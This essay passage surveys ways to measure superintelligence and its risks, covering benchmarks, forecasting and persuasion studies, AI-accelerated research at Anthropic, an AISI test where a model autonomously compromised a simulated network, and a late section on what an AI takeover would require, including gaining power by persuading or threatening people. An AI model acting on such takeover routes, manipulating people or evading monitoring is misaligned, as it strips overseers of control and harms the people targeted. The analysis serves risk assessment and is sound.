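where *k* is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because researchers can keep adding harder benchmarks, the scale has no fixed top. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, and Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) puts OpenAI's newest model roughly level with it.

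Progress since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months' worth. But the index has no human norm group, so we can't use a score of 174 to judge how far either model is above or below a person, and two models with the same score may still perform quite differently at office work.

### An exam written by the AI

A proposal that circulated in early 2026 reverses the usual arrangement by having the AI set the questions. On this view, an AI is obviously superintelligent if it can write an exam that meets three conditions:

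1. People cannot answer the questions, even if they are experts using existing software, search engines and AI models.
2. Once the AI reveals the answers, people can verify and easily understand them.
3. The AI has the answer key.

The first condition removes the test's ceiling, because nobody has to know the answers in advance. The second prevents the AI from making up nonsense and claiming that everyone else is wrong.

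Critics quickly noticed that setting a hard question can be much easier than answering one. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length and is extremely difficult to reverse. An examiner can pick 256 random bits, scramble them with a standard hash function, publish the result and ask for the original. Anyone can check a proposed answer in a moment, but a network making 10²¹ guesses a second would need about 4 × 10⁴⁸ years to try every possibility. A ten-line program could set this exam, so setting questions that no person can answer is not enough to show superintelligence.

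The same trick works with questions that people can understand. Examiners at Moscow State University once gave Jewish applicants special problems whose solutions were short but very hard to find. Because the examiners had started from the solutions, they could set these problems without being cleverer than the applicants.

The proposal therefore adds a fourth condition, that the AI must be able to solve its own exam without the key. The hash program fails this condition because it has no better way to recover the bits than anyone else.

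Even with this addition, a second copy of a model might make the same "random" choice as the first and recover the answer by imitation. This is a reason to prefer a variant in which a different AI has to solve the questions. The experts' tools also have to be older than the AI that wrote the exam. If the experts could consult a copy of that AI, they could answer anything it could, and no system would ever pass.

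The recent mathematical results come close to meeting the conditions, some more closely than others. The Riemann proof doesn't satisfy the second, because people can verify it but can't easily understand it. AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture fits better. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. To check a counterexample, a reader only has to calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which no other map can undo.

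Passing would be good evidence that an AI is better than people at the kinds of problems in its exam, but not of broad ability, because a narrow program could pass. The first chess engine to search deeper than its rivals could have set positions that grandmasters with older engines couldn't solve, found the winning moves without an answer key, and shown a line of play that anyone could follow. By the original argument, that engine would have been a superintelligence. The exam also leaves out every subject in which people can't readily confirm an answer, including most of politics and management.

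### SuperARC

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for artificial superintelligence that doesn't refer to human performance. The test starts from *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Legg and Hutter also used algorithmic complexity to weight the environments in their measure.

The idea is that understanding a sequence means finding a short rule for it. A very short program can produce a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a thousand coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the sequence, because they follow no rule. A short program can also calculate the first thousand digits of pi, yet an ordinary file-compression program, which searches for repeated patterns, compresses them no better than random digits. A test-taker who finds the short program has discovered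 a rule that a search for repeated patterns would miss.

No procedure can calculate algorithmic complexity in every case, so the researchers estimate it. They run an enormous number of small programs and count how often each output appears. Simple outputs appear often because many programs produce them. If *m* is the share of programs that produce a sequence *x*, then

complexity of *x* ≈ −log₂ *m*.

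An output that comes from 1 program in 1,024 has an estimated complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes from about 1 program in a million has 20. For longer sequences, the researchers add up the estimates for short blocks, counting each repeated block once and adding a small amount for the repetition.

In one experiment, three forecasting models had to predict the last digit of sequences of 0s and 1s. On sequences with a hidden rule, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the rate for guessing. As expected, none did much better than guessing on random sequences.

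In other experiments, general language models had to write a formula or program that reproduced a sequence. As the sequences became more complex, the models' programs became longer and less structured, and some just printed the sequence digit by digit. Leading models did better than most others, but newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The paper concludes that language models remain far from the theoretical optimum, and that developers can make further progress only by combining them with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules.

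That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for it. The language models tested include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from 2024, and later systems have since solved problems that require finding very compact explanations. The researchers also used their own method as the standard for predictions, which favours the hybrid system they built on the same principles. For a truly random sequence, a program that prints it digit by digit is close to the best possible answer.

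The approach can, though, measure ability beyond the human range. If one system writes a 400-character program for a sequence and another writes a 300-character one, anybody can run both and compare their lengths, even if no person could have found either. In general, nobody can prove that a program is the shortest possible, so a better answer may always exist. A system that kept beating all human attempts by a wide margin would be superhuman at finding rules in data. To establish that, researchers would first have to collect human attempts, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say they don't necessarily expect people to do well.

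### General relativity from what was known in 1911

Demis Hassabis's test is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity by itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). Einstein completed the theory, which explains gravity, in November 1915.

Most of the ingredients existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and had noticed that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed box. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. In general relativity, the extra turn in each orbit is

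6π*GM* / (*c*² × *a* × (1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, and *a* and *e* the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds a century.

A model could have adjusted a wrong theory until it gave that figure, since astronomers had already published the figure. The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better check, because Einstein's 1911 calculation gave about half the right value and nobody measured the effect until 1919. A model that predicted 1.75 arcseconds from its own equations could not have copied the number or fitted a theory to it.

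The test would be hard to run cleanly. A single modern introduction to a reprinted old paper could give the answer away if it were in the training data. Far less text survives from before 1912 than developers use to train current models, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little to learn from. The people running the test also know the answer, and even asking the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity is a large hint, because choosing that problem was part of Einstein's achievement.

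A model that succeeded without such hints would have shown something that the mathematical proofs do not. Alpöge and Claude knew exactly what they had to prove, and they could check by computer whether they had proved it. Einstein had to decide what a theory of gravity should explain and which familiar ideas about space and time to give up, years before any new measurement could test his answer. A model that did the same would have matched one physicist's greatest work in one field, and might still be poor at everything else. Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, so a model that did it in a week would also be several hundred times faster.

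## How much room there is above the best human minds

A model that matched Einstein might be close to the best that any intellect can do, or far below it. If the best human minds are already near the limit, no machine may ever "greatly" exceed them, as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. If they are far below it, a model that outscores every genius has left the human range but may not yet greatly exceed it. *The Power of Intelligence* observes that people often assume "ample headroom" above humans in virtually all domains without arguing for it.

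### The case for ample room

Intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein because human minds are the only ones we deal with in everyday life. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, redraws the scale with a mouse and a chimpanzee at the left, the village idiot and Einstein close together a little further along, and a long line continuing to the right. He argues that the two men have the same brain parts and differ only in minor genetic details, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

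Yudkowsky is measuring the distance between brain designs, not achievements. An ordinary person would probably not come up with general relativity even in a century, so the diagram is a poor guide to how far apart the two men's abilities are. But that gap also helps Yudkowsky's case, because if minor changes to a brain can produce an Einstein, larger changes might produce something much better.

Yudkowsky also argues that the human brain evolved for hunting and disputes over food, not for research. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight takes five minutes, a month of 16-hour days has time for 5,760 of them, far more than anyone has. It would be a strange coincidence if a brain that evolved for other purposes were nearly the best possible one for physics. He admits that his picture of the far right of the intelligence scale comes from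 science fiction, so it isn't evidence of how far the scale extends.

Genewein and colleagues offer something more concrete, a list of advantages that digital minds have over biological ones:

- *Speed.* Today's models can read several books in seconds, and more computing power can speed up their reasoning as well.
- *Memory.* A machine's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
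- *Copying.* A developer can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, pause it, restart it or move it to a better computer.
- *Sharing.* Copies can exchange their experience directly, while people have to put what they learned into words.

All of these grow with computing power. The researchers estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, enough to run 10 billion copies for each one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost less than $1,000 in ten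 years.

Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs. But they leave open whether each further gain in ability will need ten times as much computing as the last. They also mention the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that our slow communication may be useful. People can take in and pass on so little information that they have to form compact, general ideas about the world, and a machine without that limit may never learn to.

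### The case that people are near the limit

François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, thinks talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000 misunderstands intelligence. In 2026 he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, there is little left to improve. Towell quotes the claim in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and calls it "mostly wrong", but agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height.

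A guessing game illustrates such a bound. The best way to find one item among a million with yes-or-no questions is to halve the possibilities each time, which takes about 20 questions. A good player might need 22. No intellect could reliably do it in 15, because the answers to 15 questions can distinguish only 32,768 items.

Few people would deny that intelligence has some upper bound, but people disagree about how close humans are to it. Chollet accepts that even smart people fall a little short, while Yudkowsky thinks Einstein fell far short and rates him as about as efficient as the US Department of Defense, but neither has measured the gap.

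A mind at the bound could still achieve more than an equally efficient mind if it had more resources, such as speed and memory, just as an engine does more work if it burns more fuel. Chollet answers that people can get most of a machine's speed and memory from external tools, such as notebooks and computers. This is true of storage and arithmetic, but less true of connecting ideas across a whole scientific literature, because a person still has to read it.

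The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think there are few real-world tasks on which AI can far outperform people as it does in chess. In many other areas, they argue, much of the error is "irreducible" because chance affects the outcome, and trained people already make few avoidable errors.

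The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

If the true chance is 70% and the forecaster says 80%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The 0.01 comes from the forecaster's mistake. The 0.21 comes from chance, so a perfect forecaster would still score 0.21.

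But nobody can observe *q*, which also depends on what the forecaster knows. A merger that looks like a coin toss to outsiders may be nearly certain to the company's directors, and a better mind might infer what the directors know from public evidence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor mistake the limits of human ability for limits of the problem itself. Its best example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

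The investor Clifford Sosin locates the limit in the world rather than the mind. In dsebastien's summary, he separates fields like law, programming and mathematics, where reasoning alone can get from problem to answer, from complex systems like biology and economies, where somebody has to run the experiment. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project and a machine thinks *k* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

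1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*).

Suppose developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. Even an infinitely fast thinker would only cut the total from ten years to eight, a speed-up of 1.25 times.

Genewein and colleagues accept this limit too, since they list experiments that nobody can simulate among the constraints on any superintelligence. But the formula assumes that the smarter mind runs the same experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If a smarter mind chose candidates well enough that only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. In TasteVal, a model chose AI experiments more efficiently than experts did, which suggests that machines can gain in this way.

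### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test because Narayanan and Kapoor had already predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

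One season's winner may owe a good deal to luck. A more careful comparison comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where Metaculus set a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
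| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. But AI had not passed the best individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

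A second comparison gives a similar result. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute had earlier projected parity in mid-2027, a forecast cited in *AI is Not Normal Technology*.

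These ties are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but we would also see them if the bots were about to overtake people. The improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to show whether the bots are still gaining. Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that we can only rank forecasters against each other, so a tie doesn't show how far both sides are from the best possible forecast.

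Forecasting provides some evidence of a limit. On ForecastBench, forecasters see the current market price for some questions, so they could match the market by copying it. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. The price may already reflect nearly everything anybody could know, or a small advantage over it may exist but take many more questions to detect.

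Metaculus could learn more by averaging the two teams' forecasts. If both teams were at the limit, they would give nearly the same probabilities, and averaging would change little. If the average clearly beat both, each team must have known something the other missed, so neither was at the limit.

### Diagnosis

Medicine seems to show a much larger gap. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system scored 83% and the physicians scored 36%, though they could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

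The system made about a quarter as many mistakes as the physicians on the hard cases (17% against 64%), and fewer than half as many on the emergency ones. But the physicians were generalists, and a hospital would send many of the hard cases to specialists. Doctors had also already solved these cases, perhaps with more time and more tests, because a journal can only publish a case with an answer if somebody has established the diagnosis. To find out whether AI has passed the best doctors, researchers would have to give each case to a specialist in the relevant disease, or to a team of them.

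The percentage of correct diagnoses also can't rise more than 17 points above 83%, and some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because two diseases fit the same findings. A better system could still reach the answer sooner or with fewer tests, but the percentage doesn't measure either. We therefore can't learn much from either case set about how much room there is above the best doctors.

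### Persuasion

The clearest evidence that AI has passed the best people available comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political, and how much further AI moved it:

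| Human persuaders | Points moved by people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching for 43 of them included practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. Still, none of the 275 laypeople and debaters moved opinion more than the AI did. The best of them moved it by an estimated 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI. Salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and the results could be quite different in face-to-face conversation.

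The AI's advantage came from speed. It answered within a second, in 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's pace and length, it tied with the coached debaters. A conversation with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 factual claims, compared with 12 for the slowed version, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

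In Bostrom's terms, this is evidence of speed superintelligence, not quality superintelligence. It also fits Chollet's view fairly well, since the AI seems to be about as persuasive per word as the best people, but writes more words.

More speed may not make AI much more persuasive. The unrestricted AI produced words at least 500 times as fast as the debaters, but moved opinion only about 1.6 times as far. In the experiments, tripling the number of claims added about four points. Another tripling would mean more than 5,000 words per conversation, which would take most people over 20 minutes to read, so reading speed would become the limit however intelligent the AI was.

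No one has properly tested Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Surveys can't test it, because changing an answer requires no sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one experiment with money, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. But people often give to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test of this kind for that reason.

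When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Why the economy has changed so little

Employment and productivity have changed surprisingly little if superintelligence is already here, as Noah Smith argues. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month.

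One explanation is slow adoption, since an economy that hardly uses AI will benefit little from it, however intelligent it is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to rearrange their work around a new technology, as they did with electricity. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Even if AI did 3.5% of the work instantly, output per hour would rise by just 3.6%, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

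The other explanation is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. If most valuable work depends on experiments, physical labour or other people's decisions, a smarter machine would add little even if everyone used it. Sosin takes roughly this view, but dsebastien notes that he still expects an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, though not overnight.

National statistics can't yet separate the two explanations, but data from companies that already use AI for most of their work might. If adoption is the obstacle, those companies should be pulling far ahead of their competitors. If returns are diminishing, they should have gained only a little, and other companies will gain little by copying them. The comparison would have to cover several industries, because Sosin expects AI to do better in some fields, including programming, than in others. It would also need time,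 since some of the most impressive systems are only a few months old.

Productivity could also rise a great deal without any machine being much smarter than people. Companies can build more data centres and robots but not more workers, so output per person could multiply if machines that reasoned about as well as a good employee became cheap enough. We would still not know how far intelligence can exceed that of the best human minds.

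## Whether outscoring geniuses changes the danger

Machines could transform the economy or become dangerous without being much smarter than people. People who worry about superintelligence have mostly expected that, around the time it arrives, machines would begin to improve themselves rapidly and people would lose the ability to correct or stop them. Surpassing the smartest humans changes the danger only if one of these happens at that point.

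### What was supposed to happen at superintelligence

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* explains I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, a loop in which a machine that can rewrite itself produces a smarter version, which is better at rewriting itself and produces an even smarter one.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on two numbers. Suppose each generation of AI makes AI research *s* times faster, but the next advance takes *h* times as much work because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Then

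time to the next generation = time to the last one × *h* / *s*.

If *s* is 1.5 and *h* is 1.2, each generation takes 80% as long as the one before: 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7. At that rate an endless series of generations would take only five years in total, though in reality a shortage of chips or some limit on intelligence would end it. With the two numbers swapped, the generations take 12 months, then 15, then nearly 19, so progress slows even though each AI is a better researcher than the last.

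The threshold for an explosion is therefore the point at which *s* overtakes *h*. We can't work out either number from a model's rank among human test-takers. A machine could be good enough at designing AI to start the loop and still write poor novels, which would leave it far short of Bostrom's definition. A machine that met the definition might still not start the loop if its successor needed chips that took years to manufacture. Self-improvement also counts only if it makes the machine better at designing AI. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger at the board game Go than any person after a few days of playing against itself, but it didn't get better at designing Go programs.

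Control is also a separate matter from intelligence. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile" enough to tell them how to control it. People can lose control of even very simple software. The Conficker worm, released in 2008, infected millions of computers and was still on hundreds of thousands of them years later. A superintelligent system that ran on one isolated computer and only answered questions might be easier to switch off than the worm, unless it persuaded its operators not to. Control depends on where a system runs, what it can reach and whether it resists correction, which puzzle tests don't measure.

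### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on whether Good's loop has begun comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026 its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) give the main results, each compared with the pace before October 2025:

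| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's scores on its version of Epoch AI's index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | not given |

These figures compare models with earlier models, so they need no human norm group. But they depend on benchmarks, and METR warned that progress on broader, less clearly defined work may be slower. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The lower figure for all developers may mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its improvement since, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

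METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently. Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers go faster.

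Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. (Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment.) Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast.

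Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Tripling the speed with no extra computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. She compares this tenfold labour to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

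The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour accounted for 70% of the result instead of half, tripling the speed would take about five times the labour, and if it accounted for 30%, about 39 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure, but METR gave those answers little weight because the staff had not thought about them for long.

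### Whether faster research will become an explosion

Even if all of METR's estimates are right, they show only that AI makes research faster. An explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links, and asks whether it would speed up with a fixed amount of computing power:

- Better models do more research labour. Davidson thinks METR's results make this link look much stronger than he had believed.
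- More labour produces more research overall. This link could fail if experiments need more chips than a company has, however many ideas its AI can suggest.
- More research produces better models. The results make this link look a little stronger too.

Davidson is least sure of the second. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is useless without more chips. But a shortage of chips could still stop the acceleration once progress reaches several times today's pace. METR saw no sign that major bottlenecks would arise in the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Davidson concludes that the evidence for an explosion has grown but "could still go either way".

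In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the member who expected the fastest progress gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They set the threshold roughly at the point where a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. This requires AI to beat people at one job, so a model could meet the threshold and still be poor at many others.

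### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seeming likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

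On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But the filing doesn't give the models behind the forecast or the size and timing of the expected speed-up, so nobody outside the company can judge the forecast.

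A good reason to count expected progress is that benchmarks can show an acceleration only after developers have finished the research that caused it. If the pace of progress doubles and benchmarks take six months to show it, developers will by then have made as much progress as they used to make in a year. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

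It can be unclear whether a company has crossed the threshold, as it was with Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR calculated a figure of 1.97-fold from the private version of the report and considered it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. The threshold is meant as an early warning, and crossing it does not mean that disaster is close.

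Such a warning can come well before AI replaces human researchers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

Acceleration could also make AI harder to control. Anthropic warns in the filing that as Claude does more of the company's work, it "may lose visibility" into some processes, which could become hard for people to understand or control. The company plans in its safety policy to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. That depends on the searching AI being trustworthy. The loss of control that people associate with superintelligence could therefore begin gradually, as ordinary models do more work than anyone has time to check.

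### Breaking into a company network

An AI can also be dangerous without improving itself, if people use it for a harmful task that it does well. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tests this with simulated company networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has strong security controls, and its designers planted no weakness for the model to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Eight months earlier, a model had become the first to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

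The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Thesis9 stresses that the result doesn't mean anyone can use the public version to break into a real company. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

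An IQ score would have been a poor guide to this danger. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, although it belongs to the generation of models that scored 136 on TrackingAI's unpublished puzzles. Within months, OpenAI's newer models broke into the network every time. This was clearly a problem for defenders, whether or not the newer models were superintelligent.

### Why developers set thresholds by specific capability

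Developers set most of their safety thresholds by what a model can do in one dangerous area, such as hacking or automating AI research. An overall score could hide a dangerous ability. For example, a model that scores 100 at hacking and 40 at each of nine other skills would average 46, below a model that scores 60 at all ten. A rule based on the average would restrict the second model first, although the first is better at hacking.

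A specific threshold also helps a developer decide what to do. A company whose model can break into well-defended networks can block hacking requests, restrict access to the model and warn defenders. If it knew only that the model had an IQ of 150, it wouldn't know which of these measures were necessary, if any. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can also still agree on whether a model got into a network. AISI considers its result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk.

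This approach misses dangers that nobody has thought of. A model might stay below every separate threshold and still be dangerous because it combines moderate skill at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. General scores are useful here because language models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. A large jump in overall performance is therefore a reason to repeat all the specific tests and look for dangers not yet on the list.

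Specific tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure. If a model passes the hardest test available, the developer knows that the model has crossed the threshold but not by how much. Zero Energy now has this problem with the Astra models.

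### What an AI takeover would require

Noah Smith thinks superintelligence is already here but does not think it is enough for AI to take over. In his essay for Asia Times, he bets that today's AI could defeat humanity if it also had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the whole chain that produces AI. He admits he might be wrong about today's systems but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years. He suggests that people restrict at least one of the three if they don't want to hand over control of the planet.

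Smith's conditions mostly concern what AI can access and keep running, rather than how well it reasons. Without lasting memory and autonomy, it could not pursue a plan for years. Without robots or automated production, it would depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, so if it destroyed humanity, it would soon stop working too. An AI could meet all these conditions without beating people at everything, as Smith's comparison with his rabbit is meant to show.

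But people can study an AI and exploit its weaknesses, which rabbits can't do to people. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human champion, with a strategy that another program had discovered. An AI with uneven abilities might lose the same way if people found the weakness in time and the AI didn't fix it first. Smith's claim that uneven abilities would not prevent a takeover is therefore plausible but less certain than his comparison suggests.

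His conditions may also be stricter than necessary. Dictators take over countries without robots by getting other people to work for them. An AI could try to do the same by paying, persuading or threatening people, and models are already more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations. The AI would still need human workers afterwards, which would give those workers some power over it. Restricting robots would make it harder for the AI to replace them, but would not prevent this kind of takeover.

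Smith is asking what AI could do. Whether it would try is a separate question, and a test score can't answer that either.

### The Riemann proof as a warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more urgent conclusion from AI's recent success in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, since people had named it in advance for three decades. Sceptics could say of earlier results that the famous problems AI solved happened to be easy for it, but this is harder to say of the problem people had named most often.

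Yudkowsky then argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. On this view, the proof is also a warning about Good's loop.

He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the material isn't immediately deadly, but the same process might soon produce material that is. The comparison is apt because 15% is closer to weapons grade than it looks. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the start, so 15% uranium has already had roughly 85% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Engineers can calculate that share from physics, but nobody can do the same for the work between proving a theorem and starting an intelligence explosion.

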